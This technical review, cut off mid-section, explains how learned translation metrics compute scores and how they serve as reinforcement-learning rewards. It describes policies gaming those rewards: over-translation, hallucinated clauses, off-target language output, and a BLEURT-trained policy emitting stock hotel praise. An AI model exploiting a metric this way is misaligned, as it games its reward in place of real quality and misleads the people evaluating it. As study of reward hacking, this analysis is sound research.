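# Learned text-quality metrics as reinforcement learning rewards, and how models exploit them

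## What learned metrics measure and how a score becomes a reward

A learned metric is a neural network that assigns a quality score to generated text. Machine translation researchers built most of these metrics to compare systems without paying human raters every time, and their scores match human ratings more closely than older metrics that count words shared with a reference translation. When reinforcement learning uses such a score as a reward, the model being trained (the policy) shifts towards outputs that score highly, including some that are bad.

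In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open multilingual language model, to translate. The reward was a score from the learned metric MetricX, with a check that each output was in the requested language. On translations from seven languages, the model's average score on xCOMET, another learned metric, rose from 65.73 to 70.84. Its average on spBLEU, which counts word pieces shared with a human translation, fell from 15.73 to 12.38. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to over-translation, where the output contains more than the source. In one of their examples, the Chinese translation of an English sentence about making gymnastics safe adds a clause about athletes concentrating on training without worrying about safety. This translation scores −2.05 on MetricX, which runs from −25 (worst) to 0 (best).

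The drop in spBLEU would not by itself show that the translations got worse, because spBLEU also falls when a faithful translation uses different words than the reference. Researchers developed learned metrics to address this weakness.

### Why counting shared words fell short

Two of the things people want from a translation are adequacy and fluency. An adequate translation carries the meaning of the source with nothing lost, added or distorted. A fluent one is free of formatting problems and obviously broken grammar. BLEU, for years the most widely used metric in translation, approaches both indirectly, by comparing the output with a reference, a translation written by a human. It counts how many of the output's n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) also occur in the reference, allowing each n-gram of the reference to match only once. With $p_n$ for the matching share at length $n$, and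 counts pooled over the whole test set,

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4},$$

where $BP$, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of outputs that are too short.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, show that BLEU can rank a sentence with the wrong meaning above a paraphrase. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first shares two adjacent words with the reference and the second shares only one. BLEU also barely changes if an output swaps cause and effect, turning "A because B" into "B because A", when both parts are long, because most short n-grams stay the same. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, add that BLEU weights all words equally and so cannot distinguish a serious error from a trivial one.

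Researchers check metrics against human ratings, and most learned metrics also train on such ratings, so it matters what the ratings are. The main supplier is WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs yearly competitions for translation systems and for metrics. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, describe three formats:

- Direct assessment (DA) asks raters, mostly non-experts, for a score from 0 to 100.
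- Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) has professional translators mark every error with a category and a severity. A minor error generally counts 1 and a major error 5, so a translation with one major and two minor errors gets 7, and 0 is perfect.
- ESA, which WMT introduced in 2024, has expert raters mark errors and their severity and then give an overall score from 0 to 100.

MQM is the most careful of these and the most expensive. WMT has DA scores for nearly 50 language pairs and MQM scores for seven.

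Researchers often measure agreement between a metric and human raters with Kendall's tau, which is the number of translation pairs that both put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total. In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) computed it for translations into English from the 2017 competition. Sentence-level BLEU scored 0.324, the best version of BERTScore 0.580 and BLEURT 0.625. Ignoring ties, these metrics agreed with the raters on the order of about 66, 79 and 81 percent of pairs.

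### How each type of metric computes its score

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. It uses BERT, a language model pretrained to fill in masked words, to turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Write $c_{ij}$ for the similarity between token $i$ of the reference, which has $I$ tokens, and token $j$ of the output, which has $J$. Then

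$$R = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\max_{j}\, c_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max_{i}\, c_{ij}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Recall $R$ measures how well the output covers the reference, and precision $P$ how well the reference covers the output. Take the reference "the talks failed" and the output "the negotiations failed yesterday", with made-up similarities:

| | the | negotiations | failed | yesterday |
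|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| **talks** | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| **failed** | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Recall is the average of the largest number in each row, (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.90. Precision is the average of the largest number in each column, (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.90 + 0.55) / 4 ≈ 0.81. F1 is about 0.85. BLEU would have given no credit for "negotiations", while BERTScore gives nearly full credit. However, nothing in the reference supports "yesterday". Without that word, precision and F1 would both be 0.90 (ignoring the slight changes to the other vectors), so inventing it lowers F1 by less than 0.05. The matching also doesn't have to be one to one, so several output tokens can match the same reference token.

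Two refinements are optional. The first gives rare words more weight, using $\mathrm{idf}(w) = \log(M/M_w)$, where $M$ is the number of reference sentences in the test set and $M_w$ is the number that contain $w$. The second rescales the scores, which in practice fall in a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues replace $R$ with $(R-b)/(1-b)$, where $b$ is the average score of randomly paired sentences, and do the same for $P$ and $F_1$. This makes the scores easier to read without changing any ranking.

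Zhang and colleagues used rated translations to choose which layer of the network supplies BERTScore's vectors, but they did not train the metric on human ratings. They see this as an advantage, since ratings are costly and a metric fitted to them may do badly on new kinds of text. Sellam and colleagues did train BLEURT on ratings, and tried to reduce the risk of poor performance on new kinds of text. BLEURT feeds the reference and the output into BERT together, takes the vector $v$ that BERT produces for a marker at the start of the input, and predicts the rating with a linear layer, $\hat{y} = Wv + b$. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat{y}$ and the human rating. This is ordinary regression, but training data is scarce, and the 2017 training set contained only 5,360 rated translations.

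Before BLEURT trains on human ratings, it goes through an extra round of pretraining on synthetic sentence pairs. Sellam and colleagues took 1.8 million segments from Wikipedia and altered them by masking words and letting BERT fill the gaps, by translating them into another language and back, and by deleting words at random. This produced about 6.5 million altered sentences. For each pair of original and altered sentences, BLEURT learns to predict signals that take little computation, including BLEU, BERTScore, the probability of one sentence as a back-translation of the other, and whether one entails or contradicts the other. On the 2017 data, the extra pretraining raised the average tau from 0.598 to 0.625. The original BLEURT covered only English. *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English* (Sellam, Pu and colleagues, 2020) extended it to other languages and tested it on 14 language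 pairs with rating data and four without.

Neither metric takes the source sentence as input. COMET does. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, pass the source, the output and the reference separately through XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. The network combines the vectors from its layers using learned weights and averages over the tokens, which leaves one vector per sentence: $s$ for the source, $h$ for the output (the "hypothesis") and $r$ for the reference. COMET then joins these into

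$$[\,h;\ r;\ h\odot s;\ h\odot r;\ |h-s|;\ |h-r|\,],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element, and a small feed-forward network maps the result to a score. As in BLEURT, the training target is a human judgement and the loss is squared error. The vector $s$ does not appear alone because including it hardly helped: in early tests it improved 8 of 18 language pairs, by 0.0009 on average. The source enters through its product with the output and its difference from it.

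Rei and colleagues trained one version of COMET on MQM scores and another on the amount of editing a person needed to correct each translation. Their in-house MQM also includes critical errors, with weight 10, and reverses the scale so that 100 is the best score. A third version has no regression layer and learns from pairs of better and worse translations to place the better one closer to both the source and the reference. For English to German, agreement with raters was 0.248 for BLEU, 0.363 for BERTScore, and between 0.383 and 0.427 for the three COMET versions.

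BARTScore needs neither ratings nor token matching. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, use BART, a model pretrained to generate text from other text, and take as the score the probability that it assigns to one text given another. Their formula allows a weight for each token, but equal weights worked best, and *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) accordingly writes the score as a plain average:

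$$\mathrm{BARTScore} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x,\, \theta).$$

Here $y$ is the text being scored, $m$ is its number of tokens, $x$ is the text BARTScore conditions on and $\theta$ is BART's parameters. If $y$ has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, the score is (−0.69 − 1.39) / 2 ≈ −1.04, and scores closer to zero are better. The choice of $x$ and $y$ changes what the score measures. Scoring the output given the source measures what Yuan and colleagues call faithfulness. Scoring the output given the reference measures precision, and scoring the reference given the output measures recall. The mean of precision and recall is an F-score, which they used for translation.

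All of these metrics except BARTScore in its faithfulness form need a reference. Quality estimation (QE) scores a translation using only the source and the output. This is a large practical advantage for training because any text in the source language can be used as training data. But dropping the reference also removes the only independent statement of what the translation should contain.

Google's MetricX predicts a score from 0 to 25, where 0 is best, as in MQM. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) concatenate the texts with the labels "source:", "candidate:" and "reference:" and fine-tune mT5, a multilingual language model with 13 billion parameters, to predict the score. They train it first on DA ratings and then mostly on MQM ratings. The hybrid version trains on examples with the source missing, with the reference missing and with both present, so a single model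 can act as a QE metric or a reference-based one. When researchers use MetricX as a reward, they flip the sign, which gives the scale from −25 to 0 in the gymnastics example.

Juraska and colleagues also tested whether metrics detect crude defects by checking whether each original translation scored better than a damaged copy. MetricX-23, the previous version, rated the original better than the same text pasted twice in only 38 percent of cases, and better than a version with text missing in 58 percent. A hybrid MetricX-24 trained on MQM ratings without synthetic examples rated a real translation better than an empty string only 51 percent of the time, probably because the systems whose output raters score seldom produce empty strings. Adding synthetic bad translations to the training data, each with a suitable penalty, brought most of these figures above 95 percent, but it repairs only the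 defects those examples cover.

| Metric | Inputs besides the output | How it computes the score | Trains on human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | reference | shared n-grams | no |
| BERTScore | reference | token similarities | no |
| BARTScore | reference or source | generation probability | no |
| BLEURT | reference | regression | yes |
| COMET | source and reference | regression or ranking | yes |
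| MetricX | source, reference or both | regression | yes |

Regression metrics currently lead in translation. MetricX-25, which Juraska and colleagues presented in October 2025, replaces mT5 with Google's Gemma 3 and adds the names of the two languages to the input. Its hybrid version trains first on examples with only a reference, then on a mixture of examples with only the source and examples with both source and reference. On the English–German test data, its segment-level accuracy (how often it orders pairs of translations as raters do, ties included) was 55.45 percent, against 53.20 for MetricX-24, but its accuracy in ranking whole systems fell slightly. Juraska and colleagues also name a second successful family of metrics, which includes xCOMET and marks errors as well as giving a score.

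General-purpose language models now compete with both. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large models did well at ranking systems, but reference-based baseline metrics beat them at scoring individual segments. Segment-level accuracy matters more for training, which rewards individual outputs, so the dedicated metrics still have an advantage there, even leaving cost aside.

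In 2026, Liu and colleagues used MetricX-24 as the reward and evaluated with xCOMET, MetricX, spBLEU and the language model Gemini 3 Flash. The thesis *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) switches from BLEU to COMET as its main metric partway through. The next large comparison is WMT (2026), which took submissions until 2 August and meets in Budapest on 28–29 October.

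### From a score to a training signal

A policy assigns each possible output a probability, which is the product of its token probabilities: $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$, where $x$ now stands for the source and $\theta$ for the policy's parameters. Ordinary training raises the probability of the reference translation. Training on a metric is less direct, because the metric scores finished text and gradients can't pass through the discrete step of choosing words. The methods in use work around this by generating several outputs, scoring them, and changing their probabilities according to the scores.

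Minimum risk training (MRT) states this as an expected loss. Yan and colleagues define the risk over a training set $\mathcal{D}$ of sources $x$ and references $y$ as

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\ \sum_{\hat{y}\in\mathcal{Y}(x)} P(\hat{y}\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat{y},y),$$

where $\Delta$ is a loss that falls as the metric score rises and $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ is the set of all possible translations of $x$. Nobody can sum over all possible translations, so a small set of candidates stands in for them, 12 per sentence in the experiments of Yan and colleagues. Suppose there are three, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and losses 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. The risk is 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.38. Moving a probability of 0.1 from the third candidate to the second brings it down to 0.34. The gradient does just this kind of thing. For one source sentence it equals the expectation of $(\Delta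 - \mathcal{R})\,\nabla\log P$, so a training step makes candidates with below-average loss more likely and the rest less likely. In this example the first candidate, the one the policy currently prefers, loses ground too, since 0.4 is more than 0.38.

Best-of-*k* selection followed by fine-tuning is simpler. The policy generates *k* outputs for each source, then trains on the one the metric scores highest as though it were a reference. When repeated in rounds, this procedure is called RAFT, for reward-ranked fine-tuning. It can only select outputs that the policy already produces, but this is a weak safeguard against bad outputs that score highly. If such an output turns up in 1 percent of samples, a batch of 32 contains at least one with probability $1 - 0.99^{32}$, or about 28 percent, and it becomes the training target if the metric scores it above the rest.

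Liu and colleagues ran one round of this with *k* = 32 and compared it with reinforcement learning on the same reward, a combination of MetricX, a word-alignment score and the language check. The single round raised the model's average xCOMET score from 64.97 to 67.27, while reinforcement learning raised it to 71.34. spBLEU rose under both methods. Reinforcement learning, the stronger optimizer, gained more from this reasonably sound reward, and it would presumably also exploit the flaws in an unsound reward more.

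Their reinforcement learning method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same source and judges each one against the others. If output $k$ has reward $r_k$, its advantage is

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Four outputs with negated MetricX scores of −2, −3, −4 and −7 have a mean of −4, a standard deviation of about 1.87, and advantages of 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. Four outputs with nearly identical scores of −2.00, −2.01, −2.02 and −2.05 have exactly the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward, so stretching the scores, as Zhang and colleagues do with BERTScore, makes no difference to GRPO. A difference of a hundredth of a point, which may be pure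 noise in the metric, can therefore move the policy as much as a real difference in quality.

The full objective, which training maximizes, contains two brakes:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_k A_k,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_k, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_k\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right].$$

The ratio $\rho_k$ is the output's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping limits a single update. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once an output's probability has moved 20 percent in the direction its advantage favours, that output contributes no further gradient. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in total. It measures the policy's distance from a fixed model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the policy before this training (the "ref" does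 not refer to reference translations), and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight.

Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 and estimate the divergence from each output as $q - \log q - 1$, where $q$ is the output's probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ divided by its probability under the current policy. If training has made an output much more likely than it was, the penalty pushes its log-probability down with a strength of at most $\beta$, or 0.01, while an advantage of 1 pushes it up with a strength of about 1. The penalty is therefore weak, and it resists good changes as much as bad ones. With this penalty in place and MetricX as the only reward, more than 90% of the trained model's outputs were in the wrong language.

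### Optimization without training

A metric can shape outputs even if nobody changes the policy's parameters. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding samples a set $H$ of outputs for one source and uses them as stand-in references for each other. It returns the output with the best average score $M$ against the rest:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{h\in H}\ \frac{1}{|H|-1}\sum_{h'\in H,\ h'\neq h} M(h,h').$$

Suppose there are three candidates, and A and B score 0.8 against each other, A and C 0.6, and B and C 0.5. The averages for A, B and C are 0.70, 0.65 and 0.55, so MBR decoding returns A, the candidate with the highest average. The idea is that independent samples seldom share the same mistake. QE re-ranking takes less computation. It scores each candidate once with a reference-free metric and returns the one with the highest score.

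Either way, the selection process favours outputs that the metric overrates as well as those it correctly rates highly, so a high score on that metric, or on a closely related one, is weaker evidence of quality than it would be for an ordinary system. The WMT organizers, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking may favour systems that use MBR decoding or QE re-ranking, and they base the official ranking on human ratings.

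### Terms for what goes wrong

Overoptimization means that further training raises the reward while true quality falls. Early on the two usually rise together, because the metric scores most ordinary differences between translations correctly. They diverge when the policy starts producing outputs that the metric scores incorrectly. In an extreme case from the MRT experiments of Yan and colleagues, a policy rewarded by BLEURT ended up producing a stock passage of hotel praise that scores highly against any reference. A metric's good agreement with human raters offers limited protection, because that agreement was measured on the outputs of ordinary systems. Detecting overoptimization requires a measure of quality other than the reward, ideally human judgement.

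Hallucination is content in the output that the source does not support. It ranges from an added clause, like the one about training in the gymnastics sentence, to a fluent text unrelated to the source.

Off-target output is a translation in a language other than the one requested, including a copy of the source. A metric that receives only the source and the output cannot reliably penalize it, because neither text indicates which language the user requested and the translation can be excellent in every other respect. Liu and colleagues checked each output with a separate language-identification model and gave it the lowest possible reward, −25, if the language was wrong.

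## BERTScore as a reward

An output gets a high BERTScore only if its tokens resemble those of the reference. Most policies trained on BERTScore have neither collapsed nor improved much. This requirement could explain both results, so judging whether BERTScore is a safe reward or just a weak one takes some care.

### Early experiments

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2019) used BERTScore as the reward for training models to summarize news. Earlier work had used ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score that gives no credit for synonyms. Li, Lei and colleagues trained their models by policy gradient, which samples summaries and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They report that human judgements on two news datasets favoured the BERTScore reward.

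*BERTTune*, by Jauregi Unanue, Parnell and Piccardi (2021), avoids sampling. At each position $j$, a translation model assigns a probability $p_j(v)$ to every word $v$ in its vocabulary. Instead of picking one word, BERTTune passes on a weighted average of the word embeddings $e(v)$:

$$\bar{e}_j = \sum_{v} p_j(v)\, e(v).$$

Every step from the probabilities to the score is now differentiable, so the gradient shows whether to raise or lower each probability. However, during training BERTScore rates a blend of words that the model never outputs. Fine-tuning a strong baseline this way on four language pairs gained at most 0.58 points of BLEU and 0.76 points of BERTScore. The BLEU gain is mildly reassuring because BLEU wasn't the objective, but both metrics use the same references.

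Schmidt and Hofmann (2020), in *BERT as a Teacher*, used a relative of BERTScore for a harder task. Their model generates sentences with no source text, so every sentence in the training corpus counts as a reference. Comparing each output with 500,000 references would take too long, so they clustered the BERT vectors of each word into at most 100 typical uses. The reward for an output of $T$ tokens is

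$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_k\, \exp\!\big(-\gamma\,\|\phi(t)-\phi_k^{w_t}\|^2\big),$$

where $\phi(t)$ is the vector of the token at position $t$, the $\phi_k^{w_t}$ are the typical uses of that word, and $\gamma$ controls how fast the reward falls with distance. This resembles BERTScore's precision. Each output token earns credit for looking normal in its context, and nothing requires the output to cover any particular content.

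Schmidt and Hofmann trained a small recurrent network on the corpus and then switched to REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. With this reward alone, the network repeated function words and punctuation. They suspect this happened because BERT embeds very frequent tokens differently from other words. The lack of a recall term presumably contributed too, since a policy that repeats a safe token isn't penalized for what it leaves out.

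They then combined the embedding score, weighted at 0.25, with BLEU and measured quality by perplexity under GPT-2, a separate language model. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text, and lower values usually mean more natural text. Training with the mixed reward gave a perplexity of 118, compared with 224 for BLEU alone and 944 for purely supervised training. Real sentences scored 111.

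By perplexity, the policy had almost caught up with human writing, but its sentences were mostly variations on a few templates. Of the 20 samples printed in the paper, five contain "i'm scared", five end in "wasn't dead" and four consist of a name followed by "'s eyes". Direct speech appeared in 95 percent of the outputs, against 40 percent of the training data. With BLEU alone as the reward, the figure was 99 percent. The embedding reward didn't prevent the collapse, which Schmidt and Hofmann blame on the limits of REINFORCE.

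### One reward among several

Recent work tends to combine BERTScore with other rewards, which makes its own effect hard to isolate. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, trained a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters to speak as a film character. Given a video clip, character profiles and the dialogue so far, the model describes the scene, reasons about it and writes the character's next line. Training uses GRPO with four rewards:

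- a format reward for producing the three parts in order;
- a visual reward for a scene description that matches the video frames;
- a gain reward for a description and reasoning that make the reference line more probable under a frozen model;
- BERTScore F1 between the model's line and the reference line, clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

BERTScore is an awkward fit for dialogue because it compares the output with only one reply, when many could suit the scene. About 87 percent of the samples in this dataset come from dialogues that Gemini 3 Pro wrote, and the rest come from film scripts.

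GPT-5-mini judged the results for visual grounding, fit with the character and the situation, and naturalness. The average score was 69.79 after supervised fine-tuning and 73.13 after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues report no run without BERTScore, but they do report one that dropped the gain reward and kept the format, visual and BERTScore rewards. Its average was 69.90, almost the same as after supervised fine-tuning. Its naturalness score, which they describe as supervised mainly by BERTScore, was 72.24, compared with 72.08 after supervised fine-tuning. This run shows no sign that BERTScore helped, though it may have helped in combination with the gain reward.

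Wang and colleagues also compared setting all four weights to 1.0 with raising BERTScore's to 1.2. The larger weight lowered visual grounding from 74.1 to 71.39 and character fit from 70.54 to 67.29. They conclude that too much emphasis on similarity to the reference line encourages surface matching.

I would expect that effect from the formula, but these runs are poor evidence for it.

BERTScore made up 29 percent of the total weight (1.2 / 4.2) in the run with the larger BERTScore weight, and 28 percent (1.0 / 3.6) in the best run, which used 1.0 each for format and BERTScore and 0.8 each for the other two rewards. This small difference is unlikely to explain the drop in the average from 73.13 to 70.26. The main results come from single training runs, so chance may account for much of the drop.

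*Beyond Scalar Scores* (Sindhujan, Koushik et al., 2026) uses BERTScore as one of six rewards to train a quality estimation model. For each English–Malayalam translation, the model predicts a direct assessment (DA) score, names the types of error and describes the errors in words. BERTScore compares this description with one that the language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote from human annotators' remarks. Two of the other rewards cover the DA score, and the remaining three cover the error types, the length of the description and the format.

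With all six rewards, Gemma-3-4B's predicted scores had a rank correlation of 0.543 with human scores. Without the description and length rewards, the correlation was 0.571. Sindhujan and colleagues attribute the difference to noise from those two rewards, but they removed both together, and the better result also used a different weighting of the remaining rewards. The same change raised the correlation from 0.148 to 0.283 for Llama-3.2-3B and lowered it from 0.233 to 0.225 for Qwen3-4B. The correlation measures only the predicted scores, so it can't show whether BERTScore improved the descriptions.

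The two projects combine their rewards differently, which matters because BERTScore has a narrow range. Suppose a group consists of two outputs, with BERTScores of 0.88 and 0.90 and error-type scores of 0.5 and 1.0. Sindhujan and colleagues add the weighted rewards and subtract the group's mean. With equal weights, the BERTScore difference then counts a twenty-fifth as much as the error-type difference. Wang and colleagues standardize each reward within the group before adding, which would make the two differences equal.

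### Preference training on BERTScore alone

An experiment from September 2026 isolates BERTScore better. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained a model to reconstruct a text of up to 64 tokens from a single internal vector that a language model computed while reading it. Supervised training came first. They then sampled eight reconstructions per text, scored them against the original, and paired a high-scoring one $z^+$ with a low-scoring one $z^-$. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs by minimizing

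$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(z^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(z^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z^-)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the supervised model. The loss falls as the policy comes to favour $z^+$ over $z^-$ more strongly than the frozen copy does.

Zhao and colleagues compared BERTScore with two question-based rewards, one using gist questions about the text's overall meaning and the other using detail questions about a specific fact. In both, the language model Qwen3-32B answers a question about the text using only the reconstruction, then grades the answer against the original.

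| Reward | BERTScore F1 | Gist | Detail | Repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (supervised model) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.8% |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 | 0.0% |
| gist | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 | 3.1% |
| detail | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 | 1.5% |

Training on BERTScore barely changed BERTScore itself and slightly lowered both content measures. Those declines are too small to conclude much from. When Zhao and colleagues trained with their main reward under five random seeds, the improvements had a standard deviation of about 0.01, which is larger than either decline.

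The question-based rewards raised both content measures while BERTScore fell. Some of that gain may be specific to Qwen3-32B, which both supplied the reward and did the grading. The drop in BERTScore may partly reflect a real loss, since training on gist questions also lowered the overlap of names and numbers with the original from 0.232 to 0.201. Still, training on BERTScore improved neither BERTScore nor the content, so the model learned very little from it.

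A likely reason is that supervised training had already taught the model to reproduce the original token by token, which BERTScore also favours. Consistent with this, training on another token-matching reward, the overlap of names and numbers, raised that overlap only from 0.232 to 0.242 and barely changed the gist and detail scores.

This experiment used preference training on fixed pairs, not online reinforcement learning. The policy's new outputs were never scored, so training could not gradually steer it toward exploits. Zhao and colleagues also excluded repetitive reconstructions from being the preferred member of a pair, and required the preferred one to match names and numbers at least as well as the other. The absence of exploits in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that BERTScore has none.

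### Errors that cost little

BERTScore can rate a contradiction of the reference above a correct paraphrase. For example, the reference might be "the drug is safe for children" and the output "the drug is not safe for children". If each of the six shared words has a similarity of 0.95 with its counterpart, and "not" has only 0.50 with its best match, then recall is 0.95, precision is (6 × 0.95 + 0.50) / 7 ≈ 0.89, and F1 is about 0.92. A correct paraphrase such as "the medicine is harmless to kids" might have an average similarity of 0.86 in both directions, which gives an F1 of 0.86. With these made-up but plausible numbers, the policy would learn to prefer the contradiction.

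A wrong name lowers the score even less in a long sentence. Replacing one of $n$ tokens with another of similarity $c$ lowers precision and recall by about $(1-c)/n$. If "London" replaces "Paris" in a 20-token sentence and their similarity is 0.7, the drop is 0.015. Weighting rare words more heavily would increase the drop, but Wang et al. and Zhao et al. both left that option off.

The incentive to pad the output depends on which version of BERTScore serves as the reward. Extra output tokens can't lower recall, except by changing the vectors of the other tokens. A policy rewarded for recall alone could therefore add several alternatives for every uncertain word, since only the best match for each reference token counts. F1 discourages this because poorly matched tokens lower precision. If ten well-matched tokens have a similarity of 0.95 and the policy adds ten more at 0.50, recall stays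 at 0.95 but precision drops to 0.725 and F1 to 0.82.

These calculations treat the vectors as mostly fixed, but BERT's vectors change with context. Schmidt and Hofmann replaced one random word in each of 64,000 sequences of 14 tokens and found that this markedly changed the vectors across about seven words. An error can therefore also lower the similarity of the correct words around it.

In a second test, they joined halves of unrelated sentences that shared a conjunction, producing sentences such as "various aircraft safety innovations were proposed and the rooms have their own bathrooms". Their reward was higher on average for a million real sentences than for a million spliced ones, even at more than ten tokens from the conjunction. The gap was about ten times as large as with BLEU. But GRPO requires ranking a handful of samples, and a difference that appears in an average over a million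 sentences can be far too small to rank them reliably.

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". It performed much better than word-overlap metrics. Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, found that it detects wrong content words but is less sensitive to smaller errors, especially when the output closely resembles the reference in wording or style, as many outputs do after training on references.

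### Safe or merely weak

There is a good argument that BERTScore is hard to exploit. With F1 as the reward, an exact copy of the reference gets the maximum score of 1, so no bad output can score higher. A metric that predicts human ratings by regression has no such guarantee. A fixed text also can't match the tokens of many unrelated references, and BERTScore remained stable in Yan and colleagues' MRT experiments. The protection comes from matching a single reference on both precision and recall, which embeddings alone don't ensure. Schmidt and Hofmann saw repetition, but their reward had no recall term and no single reference, so their result doesn't count against this argument.

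But the guarantee applies only to the maximum score. A policy rarely samples the exact reference, and among imperfect outputs BERTScore can rank a near-copy with a reversed meaning above a sound paraphrase. The likely harm is that the policy moves towards the reference's wording at the expense of meaning, which is much harder to notice than a stock passage of hotel praise.

The evidence that BERTScore is a weak reward is more direct. BERTTune gained less than a point on either metric, the role-playing model made almost no progress without its gain reward, and preference training on BERTScore alone produced no measurable improvement. The main evidence to the contrary is the human judgements that Li, Lei and colleagues collected in 2019, when the alternative was ROUGE-L and the summarization models were far weaker.

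Both readings are probably right, because a reward that keeps outputs close to the reference adds little to supervised training on the same references and leaves little room for exploits. BERTScore's stability is a poor reason to use it as the only reward, but a reasonable one to add it to a metric ensemble, where it can limit how much the model exploits a stronger but more vulnerable metric.

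## BLEURT as a reward for translation into English

Unlike BERTScore, BLEURT does not necessarily give its highest score to a copy of the reference. This gives a policy trained on BLEURT more room to improve, but also more room to find sentences that BLEURT overrates. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) fine-tuned translation models on BLEURT and checked whether the translations had improved or the models had only learned to exploit the metric. Their translations into English probably did improve a little, but the evidence for this is weaker than the rise in BLEURT suggests.

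### Models, data and reward

The models translated into English from German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese. All were Transformers of the "base" size or smaller. Shu and colleagues first trained them in the ordinary way for 100,000 steps. The training data ranged from 608,000 sentence pairs for Romanian to 4.5 million for German. The reward was BLEURT-Base, a 12-layer version of the original English metric.

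In each fine-tuning step, the policy produced ten candidate translations per source sentence using beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps only the most probable partial ones. BLEURT scored each candidate against the reference translation. For comparison, Shu and colleagues trained a second set of models on smoothed BLEU, a variant that works on single sentences.

The policy's own ranking of its top four candidates had almost no correlation with either metric's ranking. A metric that ranks these candidates correctly could therefore improve the output considerably, just by changing which one the policy ranks first.

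### The contrastive-margin loss

Shu and colleagues started from the max-margin loss, an older method that Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, had adapted to neural models. Let $R(y)$ be the reward of candidate $y$ and $s(y)$ the policy's own score for it, which is its log-probability divided by its length. Max-margin compares $y^{+}$, the candidate with the highest reward, with $\hat{y}$, the candidate that the policy currently prefers:

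$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{max-margin}} = \max\big(0,\; m\,[R(y^{+})-R(\hat{y})] - s(y^{+}) + s(\hat{y})\big).$$

The loss is zero once the policy scores $y^{+}$ above $\hat{y}$ by at least $m$ times the difference in reward. Until then, each step raises $s(y^{+})$ and lowers $s(\hat{y})$.

Shu and colleagues found this loss unstable. A likely reason is that it always pushes down the policy's favourite, which is often a good translation that BLEURT rates only slightly below the best one. After the push, another candidate may become the favourite, and the next step pushes that one down instead. Their contrastive-margin loss replaces $\hat{y}$ with $y^{-}$, the candidate with the lowest reward:

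$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = \max\big(0,\; m\,[R(y^{+})-R(y^{-})] - s(y^{+}) + s(y^{-})\big).$$

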